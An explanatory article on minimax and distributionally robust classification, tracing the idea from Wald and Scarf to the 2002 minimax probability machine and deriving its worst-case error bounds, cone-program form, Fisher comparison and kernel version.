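# Robust classification by minimax: from the 2002 minimax probability machine to distributionally robust optimisation

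## What does it mean to train a classifier against the worst-case distribution?

Minimax classification is a branch of statistics and machine learning for cases where future data may differ from the data at hand. The designer specifies a set of probability distributions, rather than just one, and picks the classifier whose highest error across the set is as low as possible. The idea comes from the statistical decision theory of the 1930s and 1940s. It entered classification with the minimax probability machine of 2001–2002, a linear classifier that needs only the mean and covariance of each class. It is now part of the larger field of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

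### Classifiers, losses and risk

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes. The input X might be the pixels of a medical scan or the word counts of an email, and the label Y is either +1 or −1. Most classifiers compute a score f(X) and predict its sign. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of a classifier is its expected loss under some distribution P of inputs and labels, so with 0-1 loss the risk is just the error rate:

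$$R_P(f) = P(\operatorname{sign} f(X) \neq Y)$$

Nobody knows P in practice. Designers have a sample of labelled examples, and they usually choose the classifier with the lowest average loss on that sample. This is called *empirical risk minimisation*, and most machine learning uses some version of it.

The number of errors is hard to minimise directly. A small change to a linear boundary usually leaves the count unchanged, and when the count does change, it jumps, so it gives an algorithm no direction in which to move the boundary. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016) points out that finding the linear rule with the fewest training errors is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. So people replace the 0-1 loss with a *surrogate loss*, a smoother or convex function of the margin m = Y·f(X). The margin is positive when the prediction is right.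 The support vector machine uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), logistic regression uses log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses e⁻ᵐ.

*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) establishes when a low surrogate loss guarantees a low error rate. The condition is that, at every input, restricting the score to the wrong sign must strictly raise the minimum expected surrogate loss. For example, with the exponential loss at an input where 70% of the labels are +1, the best score is about 0.42 and has an expected loss of 0.92. Every score with the wrong sign has an expected loss of at least 1, so the condition holds at this input. The paper also proves that, for the exponential loss, a classifier whose error rate is θ above the best possible must have a surrogate risk at least 1 − √(1 − θ²) above the minimum. This guarantee is weaker than it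 looks, because certifying an error rate within one percentage point of the best requires a surrogate risk within 0.00005 of its minimum.

Those results compare a classifier with the best function of any kind, but designers search a limited family, such as linear rules or networks of a fixed size. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, derived bounds that take the family into account. When an attacker may perturb each input, the obvious surrogate is a convex loss evaluated at the worst perturbation. Zhong proved that this surrogate has no informative bound of this type for most families used in practice.

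### Why one distribution is not enough

Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of the scans from one hospital's machine and 30% of the scans from another's. If 95% of the training scans came from the first machine, the overall error is 3.4%, which looks acceptable. If the same classifier is then used where the two machines are equally common, the error is 16%, because a classifier's risk depends on the mixture of scans it is measured on.

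That is an example of distribution shift. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) lists it as one of several ways to go wrong. Even without a shift, a finite sample never matches the distribution it was drawn from. Neural networks that do well on ordinary test data can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed by seemingly negligible amounts.

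The finite-sample problem is worse than plain noise because the designer uses the noisy sample to choose the classifier. Some of the many candidates fit the accidents of the sample by luck, and choosing the one with the lowest training error favours them. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) write in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that several fields have described this effect under different names. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, and machine learning researchers call it overfitting.

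### The general problem

The minimax response is to stop pretending to know P. The designer writes down an *ambiguity set* 𝒫, which holds every distribution that the adversary may choose, and solves

$$\min_{f}\ \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the loss, and "sup" (supremum) means the highest value, or the ceiling that the values approach if none reaches it. If the real distribution lies in 𝒫, the real risk can't exceed the worst-case risk. There is no other guarantee, so this bound may fail if the real distribution lies outside 𝒫.

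Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that DRO includes two older frameworks as special cases. Stochastic programming, which dates from 1955, assumes one known distribution and minimises the expected loss under it. Empirical risk minimisation does the same, using the sample as the known distribution. Robust optimisation, which Kuhn and colleagues trace to a 1973 proposal by Allen Soyster, uses no probabilities and minimises the loss from the worst outcome in a set. DRO becomes stochastic programming when the ambiguity set contains only the true distribution, and robust optimisation when it contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, since the adversary can then put all the probability on the worst one.

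With 0-1 loss, minimax classification is useless if the adversary is unrestricted. If both labels are possible at even one input, the adversary can put all the probability on that input with the label the classifier gets wrong. Every classifier then has a worst-case error of 100%, so minimising that error gives no reason to prefer one over another. The value of a minimax classifier therefore depends on how the adversary is restricted, for example by fixing the means and covariances or by limiting the distance from the training data.

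### The problem as a game

The formula describes a zero-sum game: the designer picks a classifier, the adversary picks a distribution, and whatever one side loses the other gains. A small example shows most of what matters. Suppose there are only two classifiers and two distributions, with these error rates:

| | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 10% | 40% |
| Classifier 2 | 40% | 10% |

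Suppose the designer commits to a classifier and the adversary sees the choice. The adversary's *best response*, the optimal reply to a fixed choice, is B against classifier 1 and A against classifier 2, and the error is 40% either way. If the adversary commits to a distribution first instead, the designer can choose the best classifier for that distribution, and the error is 10%.

Moving second is never a disadvantage, because the second player can react to the first player's choice. The difference between the two values, here 30 percentage points, is the *duality gap*. When the gap is positive, there is no *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone. If the players start at classifier 1 and distribution A, the adversary switches to B, the designer switches to classifier 2, the adversary switches back to A, and the cycle continues indefinitely.

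The designer can fix this by choosing at random, using classifier 1 with probability p and classifier 2 otherwise. The expected error is then 40% − 30p% under A and 10% + 30p% under B, and the larger of the two is smallest at p = ½, where both equal 25%. If the adversary also randomises, playing A and B with equal probability, either classifier has an expected error of 25%. Neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form an equilibrium and the order of play no longer matters.

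Here, as in real problems, the adversary doesn't need to randomise, because a half-and-half mixture of A and B is itself a distribution. If the ambiguity set includes all such mixtures, an adversary who moves first can force an error of at least 25% with a single choice. The designer can't replace randomising by averaging two classifiers' scores, because that gives a new classifier whose errors need not match those of a random choice between the two. A designer who must pick one of the two original classifiers still faces a 40% error, so a 15-point gap remains unless the designer randomises. Rahimian and Mehrotra set out general conditions under which the two orders of play have the same value, chiefly that both players' options form convex and compact sets and that the loss has a suitable shape.

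A best response need not be an equilibrium strategy, a distinction that Shafiee and colleagues use. Against the designer's coin flip, distribution A, distribution B and every mixture of the two give an error of 25%, so all of them are best responses, but only the even mixture is an equilibrium strategy. If the adversary settled on A, the designer would drop the coin and use classifier 1, for an error of 10%. Statisticians call the adversary's equilibrium strategy the *least favourable distribution*. The minimax classifier is also optimal for that distribution, so anyone who can find the distribution can turn the worst-case problem into an ordinary one.

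### Who is the adversary?

Nothing in the mathematics depends on who picks the distribution. The interpretation depends on it a great deal.

In much of the literature the adversary is *nature*, a stand-in for the designer's ignorance. Nature doesn't choose the distribution in response to the classifier. In the example above, classifier 1 will have an error of 10% or 40% depending on the distribution of next year's scans, which nobody knows yet. The worst-case figure is then a bound, and may be a very pessimistic one. The statistician Abraham Wald acknowledged this in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), where he wrote that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. He argued only that, since the experimenter doesn't know nature's choice, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if nature did wish to maximize it.

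Kuhn and colleagues also defend DRO on psychological grounds. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, people choose between betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls and one with an unknown mix. Many prefer the known urn, even though the other offers equal or possibly better odds. Economists later built a theory of choice on this aversion to unknown odds, in which a decision-maker ranks options by their worst expected utility over a set of distributions. This is essentially the DRO problem. But the aversion is only evidence of what people prefer, so it doesn't show whether a cautious classifier will make fewer mistakes.

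The other adversary is an *attacker*, a person or program with aims, such as a spammer who rewords emails. Here the designer actually moves first by deploying a filter, and the attacker then probes it and responds, so 40% is a forecast of what a competent attacker will achieve. Choosing the classifier at random helps only if the attacker can't learn which one is in use before choosing the distribution. Otherwise the attacker can still achieve 40%.

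The two readings also call for different ambiguity sets. The set should reflect what the data leave uncertain when the adversary is nature, and what the adversary can do when it is an attacker. Mistakes in the set do more harm with an attacker, who has every reason to look for a move that the designer left out.

### Wald, Scarf and Huber

Wald outlined the minimax approach to statistics in 1939 and recognised its link to John von Neumann's theory of games in 1945. His 1950 book assumes only that the unknown distribution belongs to a given class, which would now be called an ambiguity set. A minimax solution is the decision rule with the smallest maximum risk over that class. Wald favoured this approach mainly because the alternative, averaging the risk over a prior distribution, requires a prior that often doesn't exist or that the experimenter doesn't know. Under weak conditions, the minimax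 rule is also the optimal rule for the least favourable prior.

Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of the newsvendor problem is, by common credit, the first DRO problem in the modern sense. A seller must order stock before seeing demand, and unsold items are worthless. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order with the highest worst-case expected profit. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, restate the solution. With mean μ, standard deviation σ, unit cost c, price p and η = 1 − c/p, the best order, provided η isn't too small, is

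$$q^* = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta - 1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}$$

Suppose demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and each item costs 2 and sells for 10, so that η = 0.8. The formula gives an order of 115. The worst demand distribution for that order, given the fixed mean and standard deviation, is 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2. The adversary's best response depends on the seller's decision, so if the seller orders 100 instead, the worst distribution becomes 80 or 120 with equal probability.

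Critics object to guarding against those two-point distributions because no real product sells either 90 or 140 units and never anything in between. Das and colleagues reply that the rule should be judged by the order it recommends, not by the distribution that justifies it. In the example, a seller who knew that demand was normal would order 117, almost the same as the minimax 115. The criticism is stronger when the margin is extreme. At η = 0.99 the normal order is 147 and the minimax order is 198. Scarf's rule gives the orders that an ordinary newsvendor would place if they assumed a particular heavy-tailed demand distribution with infinite variance, so whether 198 is prudent depends on whether demand might really have tails like that.

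Peter Huber applied the same kind of reasoning to bad data. In his 1964 model, most observations come from a normal distribution, but a small fraction can come from anywhere. The sample mean does badly here because a few extreme values can shift it by any amount. Huber looked for the estimator of the centre with the smallest worst-case variance in large samples. The one he found penalises small deviations by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. Kuhn and colleagues credit him with coining the term "distributional robustness" in 1981. His problem isn't quite the DRO one, because he worried about corruption in data already collected, whereas a DRO designer usually worries about future data. Many estimators from robust statistics correspond to an *optimistic* version of DRO, which optimises for the best distribution in the set instead of the worst.

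Rahimian and Mehrotra report that the name "distributionally robust optimisation" caught on after a 2010 paper by Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye. Lanckriet, El Ghaoui, Bhattacharyya and Jordan had already applied Scarf's assumption to classification, replacing the known mean and variance of demand with a known mean and covariance for each class.

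## How does the 2002 minimax classifier work?

The minimax probability machine (MPM) finds the flat boundary between two classes that has the highest guaranteed accuracy. The guarantee covers every pair of distributions with the given class means and covariances. *Minimax Probability Machine* (Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2001) introduced the method, and *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) gave a fuller account.

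### What the designer assumes

One way to calculate a classifier's error rate, called the *generative* approach, is to assume a family of distributions for each class, often the Gaussian, and fit it to the data. Lanckriet and colleagues object that the need for such an assumption "casts doubt on the generality and validity" of the result. In a Gaussian class, only 2.3% of inputs lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the real inputs have a heavier tail, the true error may be several times the predicted one, and the calculation will not show this.

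*Discriminative* methods, such as the support vector machine, usually avoid the assumption by fitting the boundary to the labelled examples without modelling the classes. The MPM still uses class-conditional distributions (the distribution of the inputs within each class), but lets the adversary choose them, subject only to the known means and covariances.

The method minimises the larger of the two classes' worst-case error rates, regardless of how common each class is. The overall error is a weighted average of the two class errors, so it can't exceed the larger worst case. That bound still holds if the class proportions change, provided that the inputs within each class keep the same mean and covariance.

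### An example with one feature

Suppose each input is a single number. The lower class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the upper class has mean 6 and standard deviation 2. The classifier is a threshold that assigns every input below it to the lower class.

Start with a threshold of 2 and ask how much of the lower class could lie at or above it. Consider the curve

$$g(x) = \left(\frac{x + 0.5}{2.5}\right)^2$$

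This curve is never negative, and it is at least 1 wherever x is 2 or more. Its average over the class therefore can't be smaller than the fraction of the class at or above 2. But the average of a quadratic depends only on the mean and the variance, which the designer knows:

$$\mathbb{E}[g(X)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[X] + 0.25}{6.25} = \frac{1 + 0 + 0.25}{6.25} = 0.2$$

So no distribution with this mean and standard deviation has more than 20% of its mass at or above 2. Other quadratics also give valid bounds, and this one gives the lowest. The same argument works for any threshold that is k standard deviations above the mean, and the bound is then

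$$P(X \geq \text{threshold}) \leq \frac{1}{1 + k^2}$$

Marshall and Olkin's *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequalities* gives this one-sided inequality alongside the more familiar two-sided one, which bounds both tails together by 1/k² and would give 25% here. Bertsimas and Popescu's *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory* (1999) traces the sharper one-sided inequality back at least to a 1937 book by Uspensky, who set it as an exercise.

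At any threshold t between the means, the lower class has a worst-case error of 1/(1 + t²). The upper class's mean is (6 − t)/2 of its own standard deviations from the threshold, so its worst-case error is 1/(1 + ((6 − t)/2)²). Raising t reduces the first error and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens when t = (6 − t)/2, so t = 2. Each mean is then two of its own standard deviations from the threshold. This distance is κ (kappa), and the worst-case error is 1/(1 + κ²) = 20% for both classes.

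A threshold at 3, the midpoint between the means, has a worst-case error of 31% for the upper class, because that class's mean is only 1.5 standard deviations away.

The adversary can actually achieve the 20%. The bound above holds with equality only if all of the lower class lies where g is exactly 0 below the threshold or exactly 1 at or above it. The only such points are −0.5 and 2, and the known mean then fixes how much mass goes on each. The upper class works the same way:

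| Class | Mass on the boundary | Remaining mass | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.2 at 2 | 0.8 at −0.5 | 0.2·2 + 0.8·(−0.5) = 0 | 0.2·2² + 0.8·0.5² = 1 |
| Upper | 0.2 at 2 | 0.8 at 7 | 0.2·2 + 0.8·7 = 6 | 0.2·4² + 0.8·1² = 4 |

Nishi's *On the Method of H. Chernoff in Classificatory Problem Between Two Categories* (1979) gives the general formula. S is the gap between the means divided by the sum of the standard deviations, here 6/3 = 2. In each class, a mass of 1/(1 + S²) lies on the boundary. The rest lies 1/S standard deviations from the class mean, on the side away from the boundary.

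The mass at 2 is exactly on the threshold, where the method counts it as an error for both classes. This convention matters little, because the adversary can move the mass slightly past the threshold, adjust the rest to keep the mean and variance, and bring the error arbitrarily close to 20%. These distributions look as artificial as the two-point demand in Scarf's newsvendor problem, but both are used only to determine the decision.

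### From one feature to many

An input with n features is a vector z. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, aᵀz = a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ, and compares it with a threshold b. The boundary aᵀz = b is a *hyperplane*, which is a line for two features and a plane for three.

Following the 2001 paper, let x stand for a random input from one class and y for a random input from the other (so y is not a label here). Their means are x̄ and ȳ. Their covariance matrices, Σₓ and Σᵧ, list the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair. The classifier should put x on the side where aᵀz ≥ b and y on the other. If α is the guaranteed accuracy, the problem is

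$$\max_{\alpha,\,a \neq 0,\,b} \alpha \quad \text{such that} \quad \inf_{x \sim (\bar{x}, \Sigma_x)} P(a^\top x \geq b) \geq \alpha, \qquad \inf_{y \sim (\bar{y}, \Sigma_y)} P(a^\top y \leq b) \geq \alpha$$

Here "inf" (infimum) is the lowest value across all distributions with the stated mean and covariance, or the floor that the values approach if none reaches it.

Each constraint covers infinitely many distributions, so a computer can't check it case by case. A theorem about moments (means, variances and similar averages) replaces each one with a single inequality. In the version that Bertsimas and Popescu prove, S is any convex set, and the highest probability that y lands in S is

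$$\sup_{y \sim (\bar{y}, \Sigma_y)} P(y \in S) = \frac{1}{1 + d^2}, \qquad d^2 = \inf_{z \in S}\ (z - \bar{y})^\top \Sigma_y^{-1} (z - \bar{y})$$

The quantity d is the *Mahalanobis distance* from the mean to the set. It measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations, so a step of a given length counts for less in directions where the class varies more.

For a linear classifier, S is everything on the wrong side of the hyperplane. Lanckriet and colleagues find the nearest point of that region with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimising under a constraint, and get

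$$d = \frac{b - a^\top \bar{y}}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_y a}}$$

The weighted sum aᵀy is a single number with mean aᵀȳ and variance aᵀΣᵧa, and d is the number of standard deviations between its mean and the threshold, so the one-feature inequality gives the bound 1/(1 + d²). The theorem also guarantees that some full n-dimensional distribution reaches this bound, and Bertsimas and Popescu construct one that uses only n + 1 points.

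The formula for d assumes that the class mean is on the correct side of the decision boundary. If it isn't, the guaranteed accuracy is zero, because the adversary can put nearly all of the class at its mean, where the classifier gets it wrong, and scatter the rest widely enough to preserve the covariance. *An Extension of a Minimax Approach to Multiple Classification* (Kitahara, Mizuno and Nakata, 2007) restates a lemma that makes this zero guarantee explicit.

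Bertsimas and Popescu credit Marshall and Olkin with the first explicit bounds of this kind for several variables, and Isii's *On sharpness of Tchebycheff-type inequalities* (1963) with extending to several variables the duality argument that shows when such bounds are the best possible. Bertsimas, Popescu and Sethuraman, in *Moment Problems and Semidefinite Optimization*, later treated moment bounds as an optimisation topic with uses including the pricing of financial derivatives. Lanckriet and colleagues took the theorem from Isii and from this later line of work.

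Using only two moments also makes computation easier. Bertsimas and Popescu prove that finding the best bound from third or higher moments is NP-hard in general. It is NP-hard even with two moments if the variables can't be negative. Word counts in a spam filter are never negative, but the MPM doesn't use this information, even though it would be useful.

### Eliminating the threshold and κ

The rest is algebra. The worst-case error of class y must be at most 1 − α, so

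$$\frac{1}{1 + d^2} \leq 1 - \alpha \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad d \geq \kappa, \qquad \text{where } \kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha}}$$

An accuracy of 80% needs κ = √(0.8/0.2) = 2, as in the example. An accuracy of 99% needs κ to be almost 10. Substituting the formula for d, and doing the same for class x, turns the two constraints into

$$a^\top \bar{x} - b \geq \kappa \sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_x a}, \qquad b - a^\top \bar{y} \geq \kappa \sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_y a}$$

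Each class mean must be on its own side of the boundary and at least κ standard deviations from it. Since κ rises with α, the designer can maximise κ instead of α.

The next step is to remove b. The two constraints say that b must lie between aᵀȳ + κ√(aᵀΣᵧa) and aᵀx̄ − κ√(aᵀΣₓa). A suitable b exists exactly when the first number is no larger than the second, which means that

$$a^\top(\bar{x} - \bar{y}) \geq \kappa\left(\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_x a} + \sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_y a}\right)$$

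As κ grows, the interval for b shrinks. At the largest possible κ it is a single point, the optimal threshold. Both constraints then hold with equality, so the two classes have the same worst-case error, a property that some later variants lack.

Only κ and a remain. For a given a, the largest κ is the gap between the projected means divided by the sum of the projected standard deviations. Multiplying a and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was, so the designer can fix the scale by setting aᵀ(x̄ − ȳ) = 1. Maximising κ is now the same as minimising the denominator:

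$$\min_a\ \sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_x a} + \sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_y a} \quad \text{such that} \quad a^\top(\bar{x} - \bar{y}) = 1$$

The optimal κ is 1 divided by the minimum, and b follows from either constraint. In the one-feature example, let x be the class with mean 6. The condition 6a = 1 gives a = 1/6, so the sum of the standard deviations is 2/6 + 1/6 = 1/2, and κ = 1/(1/2) = 2, as before.

The covariances matter once there is a second feature. Suppose it has the same means and standard deviations as the first. If the two features are uncorrelated within each class, the best boundary weights them equally, and the worst-case error falls from 20% to 11%. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 16%, because the second feature partly repeats the first. Even if all the features are uncorrelated, it takes 25 of them to bring the bound below 1%.

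The method fails if the two means coincide. Then κ is 0 and the worst-case error is 100%. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2004) write in *The Minimum Error Minimax Probability Machine* that the machine then "does not have a physical meaning". The guarantee is already useless whenever κ is below 1, because the worst-case error is then above 50% and tossing a coin for every input would give a better guarantee.

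### Solving the problem

The final problem is a *second-order cone program*. In a linear program, the objective and all the constraints are linear. A second-order cone program also allows constraints that limit the length of a vector by another variable. The expression √(aᵀΣₓa) is the length of the vector Σₓ^{1/2}a, so the MPM fits this form after adding two variables s and t:

$$\min_{a,s,t}\ s + t \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\Sigma_x^{1/2} a\| \leq s, \quad \|\Sigma_y^{1/2} a\| \leq t, \quad a^\top(\bar{x} - \bar{y}) = 1$$

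The pairs of a vector and a number that satisfy such a limit form a cone, which explains the name. The problem is convex, so any local minimum an algorithm finds is also the global minimum. If both covariance matrices are positive definite, meaning that every weighted sum of the features has some variance, there is exactly one best boundary. Kitahara and colleagues ensure this by adding a tiny constant to the diagonal of any matrix that isn't positive definite.

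This problem is surprisingly easy to solve, given how hard it is to minimise training errors directly. The MPM minimises the worst-case 0-1 error without a surrogate loss. It can do so because the set of distributions available to the adversary is so broad and regular that the worst case has a simple formula, whereas the error count on a particular sample depends on where every point falls.

General-purpose *interior-point* solvers, which approach the optimum from inside the permitted region, take at most on the order of n³ steps for n features. Estimating the covariance matrices from N examples adds about Nn² steps, as Huang and colleagues note for a close relative of the MPM. Like Lanckriet and colleagues, they compare the total computation to that of a support vector machine. Once the means and covariances are known, the number of examples no longer affects the running time.

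Lanckriet and colleagues used a simpler solver in their own experiments. They first remove the constraint by writing

$$a = a_0 + Fu, \qquad a_0 = \frac{\bar{x} - \bar{y}}{\|\bar{x} - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

where the columns of F span all the directions at right angles to x̄ − ȳ. Every choice of u now satisfies the constraint automatically. The square roots are still awkward, but any length ‖v‖ is the minimum over positive δ of ½(δ + ‖v‖²/δ), and the minimum occurs at δ = ‖v‖. Replacing both lengths in this way gives a problem in u, δ and a second auxiliary number ε.

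The solver then alternates between two steps. It first holds u fixed and sets δ and ε to the two current standard deviations. It then holds δ and ε fixed and minimises the objective over u, which is an ordinary least-squares problem because the objective is a weighted sum of squares in u. Neither step can increase the objective, and the paper states that the iteration converges to the global minimum.

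### Two growing ellipsoids

The same problem has a geometric form. In workshop slides from 2002, El Ghaoui (2002), in *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, draws an ellipsoid around each class mean, containing every point within a Mahalanobis distance κ of it:

$$\mathcal{E}_x(\kappa) = \{\bar{x} + \Sigma_x^{1/2} u : \|u\| \leq \kappa\}$$

Each ellipsoid is long in the directions where its class varies most. At κ = 0 both are single points. As κ grows, they expand at the same rate, measured in their own standard deviations, until they touch at the optimal κ. The MPM's boundary is the hyperplane that passes between them where they touch. In El Ghaoui's two-feature illustration, they touch at κ = 2.87, which gives a worst-case error of 11%. In the one-feature example, the ellipsoids are intervals. At κ = 2 they run from −2 to 2 and from 2 to 10, and meet at the threshold.

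The picture comes from the *dual* of the minimisation problem. The length of Σₓ^{1/2}a is the largest value of uᵀΣₓ^{1/2}a over all vectors u of length at most 1. Writing both lengths this way, and adding a multiplier λ for the constraint, gives a problem with a minimum over a and a maximum over u, v and λ. Convexity allows the two to change places. The minimum over a is then minus infinity unless the terms that multiply a cancel out. After dividing by λ and writing κ for 1/λ, that cancellation becomes the condition

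$$\bar{x} + \Sigma_x^{1/2} u = \bar{y} + \Sigma_y^{1/2} v, \qquad \|u\| \leq \kappa, \quad \|v\| \leq \kappa$$

where u and v are now rescaled and can have length up to κ. This says that the two ellipsoids share a point. Maximising λ means minimising κ, so the dual looks for the smallest ellipsoids that meet. *A Unified Robust Classification Model* (2012) also presents the MPM's dual as a minimisation over κ. Equivalently, the method finds the point whose larger Mahalanobis distance to the two means is as small as possible:

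$$\kappa^* = \min_z\ \max\left(\|\Sigma_x^{-1/2}(z - \bar{x})\|,\ \|\Sigma_y^{-1/2}(z - \bar{y})\|\right)$$

El Ghaoui uses the geometry to compare the MPM with the support vector machine. Suppose an adversary may move each training point anywhere within a sphere of radius ρ around it. When a hyperplane can separate the classes, the basic support vector machine finds the one that tolerates the largest ρ. The MPM does something similar with one ellipsoid per class instead of one sphere per training point. A support vector machine's boundary therefore depends on the few points nearest to it, while the MPM's depends on every point, through the means and covariances.

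### How it differs from Fisher's discriminant

Statisticians had long used means and covariances to draw linear boundaries. Fisher's discriminant picks the direction that maximises the squared gap between the projected means relative to the sum of the projected variances. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes this ratio as a kind of signal-to-noise ratio. In El Ghaoui's notation, Fisher's method looks almost identical to the minimax classifier. It minimises aᵀΣₓa + aᵀΣᵧa under the same constraint, while the minimax classifier minimises the sum of the square roots of these two terms.

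Adding standard deviations instead of variances can change the chosen direction. Suppose the projected means are 12 apart along two candidate directions. Along the first, the classes have standard deviations of 5 and 1, and along the second both have 3.5. Fisher's criterion selects the second direction, since its variances add up to 24.5 instead of 26. The MPM selects the first, since its standard deviations add up to 6 instead of 7. The worst-case error is 20% along the first direction and 25% along the second.

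Squaring gives extra weight to whichever class is more spread out. If the iterative solver starts with δ = ε, its first least-squares step gives exactly Fisher's direction, and later steps correct for the difference in spread by putting more weight on the tighter class. If the two covariance matrices are equal, or one is a multiple of the other, the minimax and Fisher directions are the same.

El Ghaoui criticises Fisher's method for having no clear way to set the threshold b and no clear probabilistic interpretation. The second criticism is a little harsh, because for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the best possible classifier uses Fisher's direction. Unlike Fisher's method, the MPM provides a threshold and an error bound without that assumption.

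### If the classes really are Gaussian

Suppose the designer knows that both classes are Gaussian and still wants to minimise the larger of the two class errors with a linear rule. The accuracy on a class whose mean is κ standard deviations from the boundary is now Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The constraints are the same, except that κ = Φ⁻¹(α) replaces κ = √(α/(1 − α)).

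Both formulas rise with α, so in both cases the designer maximises κ, and the search for a and b is identical. The Gaussian assumption leaves the hyperplane where it was and changes only the predicted error:

| κ | Worst-case error | Error if both classes are Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 0.003% |

In the example with means 0 and 6, the threshold stays at 2 and the predicted error drops from 20% to 2.3%. *Optimally Training a Cascade Classifier* (2010) gives the corresponding constraint for several families of distributions, from arbitrary to Gaussian.

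This result weakens the original objection to Gaussian models. A designer who assumed Gaussian classes and solved the minimax problem would have built the same classifier, so the assumption could only have made the error estimate wrong. Other Gaussian methods can give different classifiers. Minimising the average error instead of the larger of the two class errors usually leads to a different threshold, and the best boundary between Gaussian classes with different covariances is generally curved.

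The equivalence is still in use. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse*, study how to tell rejected loan applicants what they could change to be approved. They approximate a complicated model near each applicant with a linear classifier closely related to the MPM. They prove that their robust versions of this classifier have the same solution with or without a Gaussian assumption.

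### Earlier solutions to the same problem

Anderson and Bahadur (1962), in *Classification into two Multivariate Normal Distributions with Different Covariance Matrices*, had already shown how to find the minimax linear rule for two Gaussian classes, and Lanckriet and colleagues cite them.

Statisticians had also worked on the version without the Gaussian assumption. Nishi recounts that Herman Chernoff proved a formula in 1971 for a single feature and two equally common classes. If the designer knows the distributions, the highest average error that the adversary can force is

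$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + S^2}$$

In the running example this is 10%, half of the MPM's figure. The gap arises because Chernoff's designer sees the distributions before choosing a rule. For the two distributions in the earlier table, that designer assigns the shared point at 2 to one class, so only one class has errors. The MPM's designer must choose a threshold first, and the adversary can then put almost 20% of each class just across it.

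Isii and Taga (1978), in *Bound on the Classification Error for Discriminating Between Multivariate Populations*, extended the problem to any number of features. Their short companion piece, *Mathematical Programming Approach to a Minimax Theorem of Statistical Discrimination*, states the main results. The two orders of play have the same value if the designer may use any rule, including a randomised one, but moving first generally puts the designer at a disadvantage if the rule must be linear. Part of the MPM's 20% therefore comes from requiring a straight, deterministic boundary.

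Nishi reports that his 1977 paper analysed the MPM's exact criterion, the larger of the two worst-case class errors under a linear rule. The 2001 paper cites neither Nishi nor Isii and Taga. Its contribution was to put the problem in a form that standard software could solve for many features, and to extend it to curved boundaries.

### Curved boundaries

A flat boundary works badly for some data. Suppose one class clusters around 0, the other splits evenly between clusters around −5 and 5, and every cluster is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Both class means are 0, so κ is 0 and the linear MPM gives no guarantee of accuracy.

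Adding features solves this problem. If each input x becomes the pair (x, x²), the mean of the second feature is 1 for the first class and 26 for the other. The MPM now separates the classes with κ ≈ 2.2, for a worst-case error of about 17%. Its boundary is a straight line in the new space, at x² ≈ 4.1, which corresponds to thresholds at about −2 and 2 on the original input.

Useful feature spaces can have very many or infinitely many dimensions, so computing the new features directly may be impractical. *Kernel* methods avoid this with a function K(z₁, z₂) that gives the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors without constructing either vector. Lanckriet and colleagues used a common kernel in their experiments, the Gaussian kernel e^(−‖z₁−z₂‖²/σ), where the designer chooses σ.

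The MPM can use a kernel because its solution never needs anything outside the span of the training data. Let φ(z) be the feature vector of input z. Any part of a that is at right angles to every training point's feature vector affects neither the estimated means nor the estimated covariances, so it changes neither the objective nor the constraint. The designer can therefore write a as a weighted sum of the feature vectors of the training points:

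$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N_x} \alpha_i\, \varphi(x_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{N_y} \beta_j\, \varphi(y_j)$$

(The weights αᵢ here have nothing to do with the accuracy α.) Substituting this into the problem leaves only inner products between pairs of feature vectors, and the kernel supplies all of them. Collect the weights in a vector γ. The problem becomes

$$\min_\gamma\ \left\|\frac{\tilde{K}_x \gamma}{\sqrt{N_x}}\right\| + \left\|\frac{\tilde{K}_y \gamma}{\sqrt{N_y}}\right\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \gamma^\top(\tilde{k}_x - \tilde{k}_y) = 1$$

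The vector k̃ₓ holds each training point's average kernel value with the points of class x. The matrix K̃ₓ holds the individual kernel values after subtracting those averages, and k̃ᵧ and K̃ᵧ hold the same quantities for class y. The kernel problem is a second-order cone program of the same form as the linear one, and classifying a new input takes one kernel evaluation per training point.

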